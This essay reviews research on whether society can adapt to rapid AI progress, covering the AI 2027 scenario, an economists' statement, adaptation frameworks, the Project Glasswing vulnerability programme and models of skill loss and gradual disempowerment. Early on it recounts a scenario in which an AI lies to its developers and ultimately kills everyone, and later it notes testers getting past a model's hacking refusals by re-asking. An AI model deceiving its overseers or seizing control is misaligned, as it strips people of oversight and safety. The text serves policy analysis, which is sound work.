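In the scenario, most of society hardly responds, mainly because it doesn't know what is happening. In late 2026 the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. The Department of Defense hires OpenBrain, but its procurement rules slow the work down. In January 2027 the company decides not to release its newest model, and only about 200 of its researchers and 50 officials officially know what the model can do. A month later, AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone mentions nationalising the company, but the President only adds security requirements to a contract. According to a footnote, Congress and the courts don't step in because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and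 too poorly informed.

The public later learns through a leak that OpenBrain's AI has been lying to its developers. This causes a huge outcry, but a small group of company leaders and defence officials still decides whether to slow down. In one ending they keep racing, the government deploys the AI throughout the military, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the government combines the leading projects and brings in outside researchers, who help keep the AI under control. This saves humanity but gives a small committee enormous power.

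Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe government in nearly the same way as Narayanan and Kapoor, as cautious, late and bad at buying technology. But in *AI 2027* the important events are over before government has properly started to respond.

The assumption that the public will stay passive is easier to doubt. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Companies cannot hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, even if they keep the models inside it secret. If opponents can delay construction, they can slow the research that would happen there without knowing anything about it.

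In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Measured quantities had advanced at very roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. If the whole scenario unfolded at that pace, it would end some time in 2029 instead of late 2027. But the results provide little evidence about the feedback loop, because Kokotajlo and his co-authors based their forecasts for 2025 and 2026 largely on existing trends and assumed major effects from AI-driven research only after that. They also explained in November 2025 that, when they published the scenario, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and their median dates were somewhat later.

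The group's more recent work uses a slower takeoff. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds a model around an example from that work, in which 18 months separate AI that automates machine-learning engineering from AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With Gan's settings, capability gets halfway after about 15 months, so a government that planned to act at the halfway point would have only about three months left. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how risky it would be to adapt by watching AI progress and trying to keep pace with it.

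The AI Futures Project now proposes slowing AI development to gain more time. Under its Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause development in 2035 when AI matches the top human experts, and resume in 2040. Gan finds that such a pause becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts, because computing power keeps growing and a country that cheats can catch up sooner. In Gan's main example, the two countries have reason to keep to the agreement for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, still well short of Plan A's five-year pause.

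### Why economists who disagree signed the same statement

On 13 July 2026, economists made part of this argument in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's 88-word statement *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. They mention large-scale job displacement as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and to build institutions that steer it towards complementing humans.

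The organisers were Cunningham, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, who co-authored the J-curve theory. Korinek was on leave at Anthropic at the time. More than 200 people had signed by the day of release, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later the number was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Krugman signed, as did Tyler Cowen and Niall Ferguson, who are usually to his right politically.

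The wording made this easier because every statement about the future contains "may" or "could", and the text includes no probabilities or policies. An economist who puts the chance of a transformation at 10 percent can sign alongside one who puts it at 90 percent, since both may consider it worth preparing for.

Fast change also worries economists who do not expect AI to make the world much richer. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, one of the laureates, has been a leading sceptic about AI and productivity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, recalls that Acemoglu called much of the discussion "brainless", and that many of his projections puzzled Brynjolfsson. Both signed. In China Daily's *Tech experts, economists warn of rapid AI disruption* (2026), Acemoglu explains that AI would do great harm to people's livelihoods if it did what robots did in manufacturing, but in less time.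 That could happen without self-improving AI, and even without a productivity boom, as long as employers replaced people quickly.

Acemoglu also helped to revise the text. He has said that he could not sign the first version, and that he wholeheartedly agrees with the final passage about complementing humans. The economics blogger Noah Smith quotes him on Noahpinion, in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, but gives that passage as a reason for not signing himself. Smith argues that inventors cannot tell in advance whether a technology will replace workers or help them. For instance, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted the end of human radiologists, but hospitals then hired more of them. Smith was also reluctant to endorse policies that the organisers had not yet written. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting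 before they had any idea what they were doing.

Smith adds that American employment rates have barely changed since before ChatGPT. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks mass job loss has begun, but the statement is about the next ten years. His doubts about steering are harder to answer. A fast transition would make them more serious, because governments would have less time to find out which policies had backfired.

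The statement's signatories agreed that a compressed transition is possible and that they are not ready for it. This does not show that most economists expect one. Cunningham said at the time that it was extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what would happen next. Two months later he published a calibration in which the loop was still too weak.

### Fast laboratories and a slow economy

Even if the loop does become strong enough, the economy might still change slowly. Cunningham and colleagues show why by distinguishing *narrow* capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from *broad* capability, which raises output in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability appears in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, so AI could keep getting better at training AI while remaining mediocre at running a hospital ward.

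They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, because AI improves fastest on tasks with quick and reliable checks. A computer can test within seconds whether new code runs faster, whereas a school reform may take ten years to show its effects, and people will still argue about what caused them. AI might therefore solve famous problems in mathematics and help chemists find new materials while hardly improving at work whose results are harder to check. This gap may not last, because an AI system that was good only at research might find a way for models to learn from very few examples, and those models could then learn the other work too.

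There is little sign so far of a broad acceleration in the economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The slow-diffusion view could remain correct about jobs and wages for years after AI research had accelerated sharply. The last step of the compressed-transition argument is therefore its weakest, at least as a forecast about the whole economy.

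Some people find a narrow acceleration more worrying because it would remove the usual warnings. Legislatures tend to act after voters have seen layoffs or accidents, and there might be few of either. The public already learns about new capabilities months after the companies do. If AI progresses ten times as fast as usual, a public that is six months behind misses what would ordinarily be five years of progress. This is why Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect a few company leaders and officials to make the crucial decisions with little oversight.

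Some dangerous abilities are also narrow. Hacking resembles other programming in that the attacker finds out at once whether it worked. In *AI 2027*, the training that makes OpenBrain's models good at writing code also makes them good at hacking. Cunningham and colleagues add that a laboratory with a small technical lead could quickly become far more powerful than its rivals, and that developers would have less time to put safeguards in place.

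A narrow acceleration also has advantages. Most workers would keep their jobs for longer, which would leave time for retraining, and governments could inspect a handful of AI companies far more easily than every employer in the country. But they would need information from inside those companies, because employment statistics could look the same whether the loop was weak or already sustaining itself. Sarma and colleagues consider annual assessments too slow for a transition in the late 2020s and suggest agreeing in advance on signs that should make governments revise their plans. One is that AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. They expect individual laboratories to be reluctant to share such figures for competitive reasons, so industry agreements or government may have to arrange it.

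## The planned-adaptation view: reducing harm at a given level of AI use

Early signs of an acceleration help a government only if it has a response ready. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow diffusion to leave time to prepare one, while Kokotajlo and his co-authors fear there will be too little time. Bernardi and colleagues, who published their framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025, ask how much harm each capability will do once people have access to it, and how society can reduce that harm. They don't try to settle when each capability will arrive.

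In the planned-adaptation view, adaptation means reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. For example, criminals can now use AI to imitate voices, so a bank might start phoning customers back before making large transfers. The voice generators would still be as capable and widely used as before, but they would do less damage. A law that stops a company from training a model is not adaptation in this sense, because it changes which capabilities exist.

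### From a forged recording to a disputed election

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from a capability to its social effects into steps. Once a system has spread, someone *uses* it dangerously, the use causes an *initial harm*, and that harm has a wider *impact*. Avoidance measures make the dangerous use less likely, defence measures prevent or reduce the initial harm, and remedies limit the wider impact.

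One of their examples is election manipulation. Suppose someone generates a recording two days before a vote in which a candidate tells her supporters that polling day has moved. The initial harm is that some of them believe it and stay home. The impact may be that the wrong candidate wins. Even if few people fall for it, voters may trust the result less, and politicians gain a "liar's dividend" because they can dismiss genuine recordings as fake when everyone knows how easy forgery is.

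To avoid this use, governments can make such forgeries a crime, and platforms can require proof that a human controls each account, to make it harder for bots to spread the forged recording. To defend voters who hear it anyway, platforms can label it or attach corrections, and broadcasters can publish genuine recordings with a verifiable record of their origin. In an extreme case, the remedy is to rerun the vote, as has happened in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia.

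None of these measures is very reliable alone. A criminal law does little against a forger abroad, and a correction must reach everyone who heard the recording within two days. Rerunning an election requires strong evidence and can take years. Berlin, for example, repeated part of Germany's 2021 federal election in 2024. Public campaigns that teach people to distrust recordings could even increase the liar's dividend.

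A simple formula shows why several imperfect measures can still be worthwhile:

expected harm = N × p × L

Here N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt causes an initial harm, and L is the average loss that follows. Avoidance lowers N, defence lowers p and remedies lower L. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts, a tenth of them succeed, and each success costs $50,000, for a total of $5 million. If avoidance, defence and remedies each cut their factor by 30 percent, the total falls by about two thirds, to $1.7 million. But if AI then becomes so cheap that the number of attempts triples, the total rises back above $5 million. Society has still adapted by Bernardi and colleagues' definition, because the harm would otherwise have been $15 million, but people would not feel safer than they did at the start.

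Adaptation therefore has to continue as AI spreads. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which a society identifies risks, looks for suitable responses, carries them out and measures whether they work. They call the ability to do this *resilience*, which is close in meaning to adaptive capacity. The cycle can sometimes start before the harm does. For example, the US government research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding software flaws.

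### Why limits on capability lose force

Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons not to rely only on limiting what developers build and who can use it. These limits become less feasible as smaller groups learn to train advanced systems, they sometimes fail, and they obstruct good uses along with bad ones.

The first reason can be illustrated with an example. If each developer has a 95 percent chance of keeping a dangerous capability out of the wrong hands, and their failures are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is 77 percent with five developers but only 36 percent with twenty. One failure may be enough to cause harm, particularly if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because nobody can recall the copies.

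The number of developers grows because costs fall. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes the frontier, which gets more expensive to reach every year, from any fixed level of capability, which gets much cheaper after someone first reaches it. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government worried about terrorists has to restrict a fixed level, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Toner compares this to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that real nuclear controls have involved a treaty, an inspection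 agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that they were enforceable only because bombs depend on enriched uranium.

Recent evidence supports the second reason. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused to help with hacking tasks, and that its testers could get past the refusals by asking again a few times.

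As for the third, attackers and defenders can use the same model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model-hosting company Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. A critic of open release replies in the same article that attackers still adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. That is a reason both to delay the release of dangerous models and to start improving hospitals' defences early.

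Bernardi and colleagues want to keep limits on capability. They worry that readers will take their argument as a case for abandoning them, and they write that adaptation should not give developers free rein to take risks.

### How far the climate comparison goes

Climate policy has long separated mitigation, which reduces emissions, from adaptation, which reduces the damage from whatever warming occurs. Comparing AI policy with climate policy makes it easier to see that a society can need both. A town can build a sea wall while still trying to cut emissions, and it would be foolish to delay the wall until a climate treaty succeeds.

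But adaptation to AI is harder to plan than adaptation to climate change. Bernardi and colleagues point out that AI changes faster, and that its part in causing a harm is often far more indirect and unpredictable than that of greenhouse gases. An engineer can design a sea wall from decades of tide records, whereas an election official has no comparable record of how forged recordings change votes. Attackers also look for gaps in defences, so a defence against misuse can lose its value because it worked and they moved on to something else.

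Smoking may be a better comparison for the politics. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to act on it, even after its harms were widely understood.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner proposes using the time before a capability spreads, rather than trying to prevent its spread indefinitely. She calls the time between a capability appearing in the best models and appearing in widely available ones an *adaptation buffer*. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

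The buffer usually starts when a frontier model first shows the capability, or earlier if researchers can clearly forecast it, and ends when the capability becomes widely available. Developers can lengthen it by delaying wide release, and testers can lengthen it by giving earlier warning. Toner thought that early warning had already come for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so. Her suggestions for using that time include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She says that she is no expert in biosecurity and offers them only as a sketch.

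The best current estimates of the buffer's length are for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks where they must carry out a whole attack. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

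CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October 2026, later estimates that its successor, GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI had found an average lag of only four months on its general index, so a forecaster who applies that figure to hacking may underestimate the lag.

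For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find previously unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them, largely without human help. Anthropic started giving selected defenders access on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models followed four to seven months behind, a comparable model would become available for anyone to download sometime between early August and early November. With the 2025 lag, defenders would have had until sometime between October and February 2027.

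This calculation assumes a steady lag. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will soon repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made. Its simulated networks had no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-run company.

### What defenders did with early access

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because, in its view, no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It gave access to about 50 partners through its Project Glasswing programme. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Limiting access in this way was an attempt to create an adaptation buffer, and a form of the staged release that Bernardi and colleagues recommend.

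Organisations that controlled their own code made quick progress. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives part of the credit to the developers' own improved methods of steering the models and filtering out false alarms. A defender who gets the model without learning such methods would presumably benefit less.

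Open-source software, however, often depends on volunteers to maintain it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and, by the same date, had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic expected many more fixes soon, since maintainers customarily have 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

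Anthropic's public records showed few new fixes that autumn. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes in September. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 in November, only 15 more. Over the same two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings, for a total of 37,966.

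Most of the 37,966 findings are candidates that nobody has checked, so dividing 217 by that total would give an unfairly low fix rate. A better figure can be calculated from the breakdown in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the roughly 5,100 reports they had received, not counting duplicates and withdrawals. By a later count, Anthropic had confirmed 629 fixes among 5,087 flaws, or 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Anthropic has said that it probably misses some fixes because projects do not always announce them. On either count, most of the reported flaws were still open when the estimated buffer had run out or nearly run out.

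A shortage of people's time slowed the work both at Anthropic and among software maintainers. In October Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. It then launched a tool that let maintainers request scans and check the results themselves, which moved some of the work to maintainers who were already short of time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the tool's reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

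Companies that repair their own code, by contrast, have fixed many flaws. Customers used an Anthropic security product to fix more than 2,100 in three weeks, and Anthropic says that more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems are now fixed. Early access gave useful time to organisations with paid staff and the authority to change their software, but it mostly gave the others a longer list of problems.

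Attackers do not seem to have exploited many of those flaws so far. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks on only two of them. This could mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers.

Fixing a flaw can also help attackers exploit it. Firefox's developers publish the code for their fixes before users receive the update, and that code shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI's researchers reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An open-weight model that is months behind at finding unknown flaws may already be good enough to exploit known ones. For this kind of attack the buffer no longer exists, and defenders have to get updates to users faster. Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure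 period for serious flaws to 30 days from January 2027, which would push maintainers to release updates sooner but give the slowest of them even less time.

Z.ai also tried a staged release. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Fixing one serious open-source flaw takes about that long.

### Harms that adaptation cannot absorb

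Bernardi and colleagues concede that adaptation needs considerable investment and that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them. Toner doubts that society could cope, even with good use of every buffer, if several new threats arrived within a few years along with economic disruption and international conflict.

Some harms are also too severe to allow even once. Measures that stop 99 out of 100 attempted attacks would protect very well against fraud but poorly against an engineered pandemic. Other harms become harder to reverse if the response is late. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a labour-market shock that leads to social instability, which would be harder to deal with than the early stages of automation.

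The framework is weakest where AI takes over important decisions. Bernardi and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight, limiting automation in high-stakes roles until systems have proved trustworthy and, as a remedy, removing harmful AI decision-makers from power. That remedy works only while people still have enough power to use it. Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument because society has long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than humans.

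Even a successful response may not last. Mozilla had searched Firefox for flaws with one of the best models of early 2026, and two versions later a better model found hundreds more. Toner recommends building defences that improve as AI does, such as security tools that can switch to each new model. Laws, hospital procedures and staff training are harder to keep up to date in this way. If a new dangerous capability arrives every six months and each response takes eighteen, a government always has three responses under way. If the interval shrinks to three months, it needs six, and an agency with enough staff for three falls further behind with each new capability.

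## Overwhelm and maladaptation: responses that come too late or go wrong

An agency with enough staff for three responses at a time can keep working at that rate when more threats arrive. In other organisations, the backlog slows the work. Suppose ten caseworkers in a benefits office can each settle 20 claims a day, 150 new claims arrive daily, and every 100 overdue claims generate enough phone calls to occupy one caseworker. With 200 overdue claims, the other eight caseworkers still settle 160 a day and the backlog shrinks. With 300, the remaining seven settle only 140, so the backlog grows until all ten are answering the phone.

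This is overwhelm, where the response weakens as the need for it grows. Maladaptation is harder to spot because the response seems to work. The same office might clear its backlog with an AI system and stop training caseworkers. Claimants would get faster decisions for years. Then the law would change in a way the system could not handle, and nobody in the office would know how to judge a claim.

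### Cultural lag, future shock and the turning point

In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn introduced the idea of *cultural lag*. Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, summarises it as the claim that technology changes faster than institutions do, which leaves society badly adjusted in the meantime. For example, manufacturers began using white phosphorus in matches in 1830, and it destroyed the jaws of factory workers, but governments did not widely ban it until 1912.

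The American writer Alvin Toffler made a stronger claim than Ogburn. He coined the term *future shock* in 1965 and expanded on it in a 1970 book. He defined it as "the dizzying disorientation brought on by the premature arrival of the future", and expected most people to become less and less able to deal rationally with their surroundings. This is a claim about overwhelm, because a society in future shock gets worse at responding as change speeds up, rather than only responding late as in Ogburn's cultural lag.

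Carlota Perez, who studies technological revolutions, gave a more hopeful account in 2002, in which society goes through a crisis that can be severe but comes out of it. In Kim's summary, each revolution starts with an *installation period* of creative destruction and ends with a *deployment period* in which the benefits spread widely. The crisis, called the *turning point*, comes between the two periods, when the new technology has outgrown the old institutions.

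The writer Jason Crawford has responded to worries like Toffler's by arguing that progress also makes people better at adapting. In the 1840s, potato blight killed a million people in Ireland and drove another million to emigrate, together a quarter of the population. Crawford doubts that any modern event has done the same to a developed country. Radium paint, which factories used from about 1914, damaged workers' jaws much as white phosphorus had. It was gone by 1960 or 1970, so society took at most 56 years to deal with it, compared with 82 for phosphorus.

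Crawford gives two reasons for the improvement. Scientists now detect problems earlier. For example, they noticed that the ozone layer was thinning and forecast the effects before it did widespread harm. Modern communications, transport and manufacturing also make it easier to respond. He admits that he chose his examples off the top of his head and may have picked ones that support his argument, and he does not claim that the trend must continue.

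His argument does show that fast change alone is not evidence of overwhelm, because adaptive capacity may be rising too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about control over AI: safeguards may have enough margin to absorb a widening gap, and a gap may already be unsafe even if it never widens.

But an improvement from 82 years to 56 would help little if AI transformed an industry in five. Detection has also improved more than some kinds of response, as in Project Glasswing, where AI found software flaws faster than volunteers could fix them. Better detection can even add to overwhelm if people already too busy to act on warnings receive more of them.

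### What a year's delay costs in one model

Kim, an independent researcher, turns the ideas of Ogburn and Perez into the *Socio-Institutional Asynchrony Model*. It represents the spread of generative AI and the spread of regulation as two S-shaped curves and adds up the gap between them. With t as the number of years since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the equations are:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.386(t − 1)))

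I(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−n(t − m))), where n = 4.39/D and m = L + D/2

burden = ∫ max(S(t) − I(t), 0) dt, from t = 0 to t = 15

S is the spread of the technology and I is the coverage of the rules, both on a scale from 0 to 1. L is the delay before the rules begin to take effect, which Kim defines as reaching 10 percent coverage. D is the time coverage takes to rise from 10 to 90 percent, so the midpoint m comes half of D after the rules begin to take effect. The burden is measured in years and counts only the periods when S is greater than I. A burden of 1.5 is equivalent to a year and a half with the technology everywhere and no rules at all.

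Kim uses the model to compare two policies. A government can start a year earlier, which lowers L, or it can complete the rollout in half the time, which lowers D. Kim calls the faster rollout "enforcement efficiency", although the model does not represent how strictly anyone enforces the rules.

| Policy | Start (L) | Rollout (D) | Midpoint (m) | Burden | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.67 years | 2 years | 2.67 years | 1.51 | – |
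| Start a year earlier | 0.67 | 2 | 1.67 | 0.54 | 64.2% |
| Halve the rollout | 1.67 | 1 | 2.17 | 1.05 | 30.3% |

Starting earlier is about twice as effective in this comparison. Kim concludes that governments should issue preliminary guidelines quickly instead of waiting for a flawless law.

The two-to-one result comes almost entirely from the formula for the midpoint. Taking a year off L moves the midpoint by a year, while taking a year off D moves it by six months. The model doesn't include the cost of either policy, so it can't be used to decide which one a government should choose. If an agency could shorten a rollout by two years as easily as it could start one year earlier, much of the advantage of starting earlier would disappear.

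Only a few of the inputs come from observation. L is the 20 months between ChatGPT's launch and the European Union's AI Act coming into force, and D is the two years the Act's original timetable allowed before most of its rules applied. The steepness of the technology curve comes from an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models doubled every six months.

The rest of the model is assumed. Kim treats the growth of computing power as the spread of AI through society, and describes this as a maximum-pressure case. Kim counts the Act's entry into force as 10 percent coverage and sets coverage at 90 percent two years later, whether or not companies are complying by then. Kim also places the midpoint of AI's spread one year after ChatGPT's launch, without giving a source. That date affects the result more than anything else in the model. If the midpoint came after five years instead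 of one, the rules would be ahead of the technology throughout and the burden would be zero. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect diffusion to take decades, could therefore accept all the equations and conclude that Europe had acted in time.

Kim says the percentages illustrate a general tendency and are not predictions. Even as an illustration, the model describes only lag. In it, regulation always reaches full coverage at the same speed, however large the gap becomes, so nobody is ever overwhelmed. The model also treats a harmful rule the same as a useful one if both arrive on the same day.

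### How coping becomes dependence

A response that arrives on time can still leave people worse off. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Institutions Must Lead Now in Building Up Human Resilience*, a collection of expert essays, Fernando Barrio of Queen Mary University of London expects many people to learn how to phrase requests and appeals so that automated systems accept them. He considers this closer to coping than to resilience, because a resilient person could also step outside the system and refuse an unjust decision. He writes that adaptation without that option becomes dependency.

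Dependence on AI would be especially hard to undo if people lost the skills to manage without it. In two recent models, people can lose these skills suddenly, after a long period in which nothing seems wrong.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models human capability and the share of work that people delegate to AI. In the model, capability grows with practice and fades with delegation. People delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate more. This creates a loop in which, for example, a doctor who relies on AI to read scans gets less practice, falls further behind the AI and has more reason to rely on it.

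The estimates of how fast skills fade come from studies of students and several professions. In one study, students who had used GPT-4 without restrictions scored 17 percent lower than other students when they had to work without it. In another, doctors who lost access to AI after 12 weeks became 21 percent less successful at finding precancerous growths.

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people who could delegate to AI systems of different strengths, measured on a scale where 1 means expert human level. Average human capability stayed above 0.8 as long as AI ability was below 0.8. It fell to 0.59 when AI ability reached 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.9 and to 0.05 at 0.95. They put the threshold for this drop at about 0.85, with a range of 0.82 to 0.92 under other settings. The *enrichment paradox* of the title is that a modest improvement in a useful tool can destroy its users' skills.

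This threshold appears only in the simulation. In the underlying equations, a fully skilled population that does not delegate remains stable until AI reaches 1. The simulated population leaves that state sooner because random variation makes some people dependent early.

Park and colleagues say that the threshold is a hypothesis. The studies they draw on show that unused skills fade, but not that a whole profession's skills collapse at a certain level of AI ability. Their model also holds AI ability constant. They estimated that ability from four professional benchmarks, and GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023, already past the threshold. They treat such scores as upper bounds because benchmarks may overstate how well AI performs in real work, so it is unclear when to expect the collapse.

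Their policy result is also less encouraging than it sounds, because most of the skill is still lost. With AI at 0.9, requiring people to work without it one day in five preserves 92 percent more capability than doing nothing, but that only raises it from 0.16 to 0.31. In the simulation, keeping slightly more than half requires two days in five without AI.

Their model also does not provide strong evidence that the loss is permanent. They write that recovery could take centuries, but in one of their tests it took only 2.8 times as long when almost nothing remained to relearn from. Dependence persists in the model mainly because people keep delegating to AI that is still available and still better.

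### A tipping point that can be checked by hand

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models a different loss, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. People maintain it through exploration: diagnosing a fault themselves, trying alternatives and correcting their own mistakes. An AI system that supplies the answer immediately makes familiar work faster but removes this exploration. In the version of the model that Battu uses for his examples, the ability changes at the rate:

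dz/dt = ηsz²(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

Here z is the ability and s is the amount of exploration, both between 0 and 1. The first term is the ability people gain by exploring, at a rate set by η, and the second is the ability they lose through routine work, at a rate set by ρ. The first term squares z, so a weak ability is disproportionately hard to rebuild, perhaps because few mentors are left.

The ability holds steady when gains equal losses. Dividing both terms by z gives ηsz(1 − z) = ρ(1 − s). The product z(1 − z) can never exceed one quarter, so there is a limit to how much loss the gains can offset. Below a critical amount of exploration, losses are larger than gains at every level of ability, and z falls towards zero. That amount is:

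critical s = 4ρ / (η + 4ρ)

Battu's example uses η = 4 and ρ = 1, which makes the critical value 0.5. People explore at 0.85 without AI, and exploration falls by 0.6 as AI use rises from 0 to 1. The ability then settles at these levels:

| AI use | Exploration (s) | Ability in the long run (z) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 0.58 | 0.502 | 0.54 |
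| 0.60 | 0.49 | 0 |

Raising AI use from zero to 0.58 removes less than half of the ability, and a small further increase removes the rest. An organisation that raised its AI use gradually and watched for trouble would get little warning.

Giving up AI may not reverse the damage. If z has fallen low enough, losses exceed gains even at the original level of exploration, and only retraining can restore the ability. With Battu's numbers, however, this happens only when z is below about 0.05, so anyone who stopped using AI before losing nearly all of the ability would recover without retraining.

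Battu has not fitted the numbers to data. The tipping point also depends on the assumption that weak abilities are disproportionately hard to rebuild. If they were relatively easy to rebuild, as basic skills often are for someone who once had them, recovery would be smooth. He suggests testing this by giving groups the same access to AI at the end of an experiment but different amounts beforehand. If only current use matters, the groups should cope equally well with a new problem.

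In the model, AI can also strengthen people's abilities. A system that asked a mechanic for a diagnosis before offering its own, or suggested several explanations to compare, might increase exploration. In one supporting study that Park and colleagues cite, students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers did no worse afterwards than students who had worked without AI.

Companies may still prefer systems that give the answer straight away. These save the user time now, but the downsides come later and fall partly on colleagues, future employers and the public. In Battu's model, people who give these downsides less weight than society does use too much AI, even though they judge their own interests correctly.

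### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply a similar argument to whole societies. They think economies, cultures and governments serve human interests partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot function without people. A company that mistreats its staff may lose them. A government that loses the support of its officials and soldiers cannot carry out its orders, and in most countries it depends on taxes from people's wages. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, this dependence weakens, and so does the pressure to treat people well.

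Individually reasonable decisions to use AI can together leave people with less influence over what the economy produces, which ideas spread and how the state uses its power, even if no AI system rebels or deceives anyone. An insurer automates its claims department because its competitors have done so and cut their prices. A newspaper publishes articles written by AI because readers like them and they cost almost nothing. A ministry lets AI draft regulations because it works faster and makes fewer mistakes than its staff. Organisations that refuse to use AI in these ways are likely to lose customers, readers or time.

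Solving a problem in one system can make people more dependent on another. If AI eliminated most wages, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would have enough to live on, but they would rely entirely on a state that no longer needed their labour or taxes. They could still vote, but AI would produce much of what they read about the candidates. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because their rulers need taxpayers' consent less.

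Kulveit and colleagues distinguish losing influence relative to AI from losing the means to meet basic needs. People could become richer every year while their share of power shrank, and the growing wealth would hide the loss. By the time their living standards began to fall, they might have no effective way to object. Kulveit and colleagues believe this could end in a permanent loss of human control, and that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe.

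Some critics accept that power would shift but expect it to go to other humans. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader imagined companies run by AI and owned by shareholders, who would still collect the profits and decide how to spend them. The reader argued that the resulting extreme inequality would be bad but would not disempower everyone, and asked for a plausible story in which the shareholders lose their purchasing power too.

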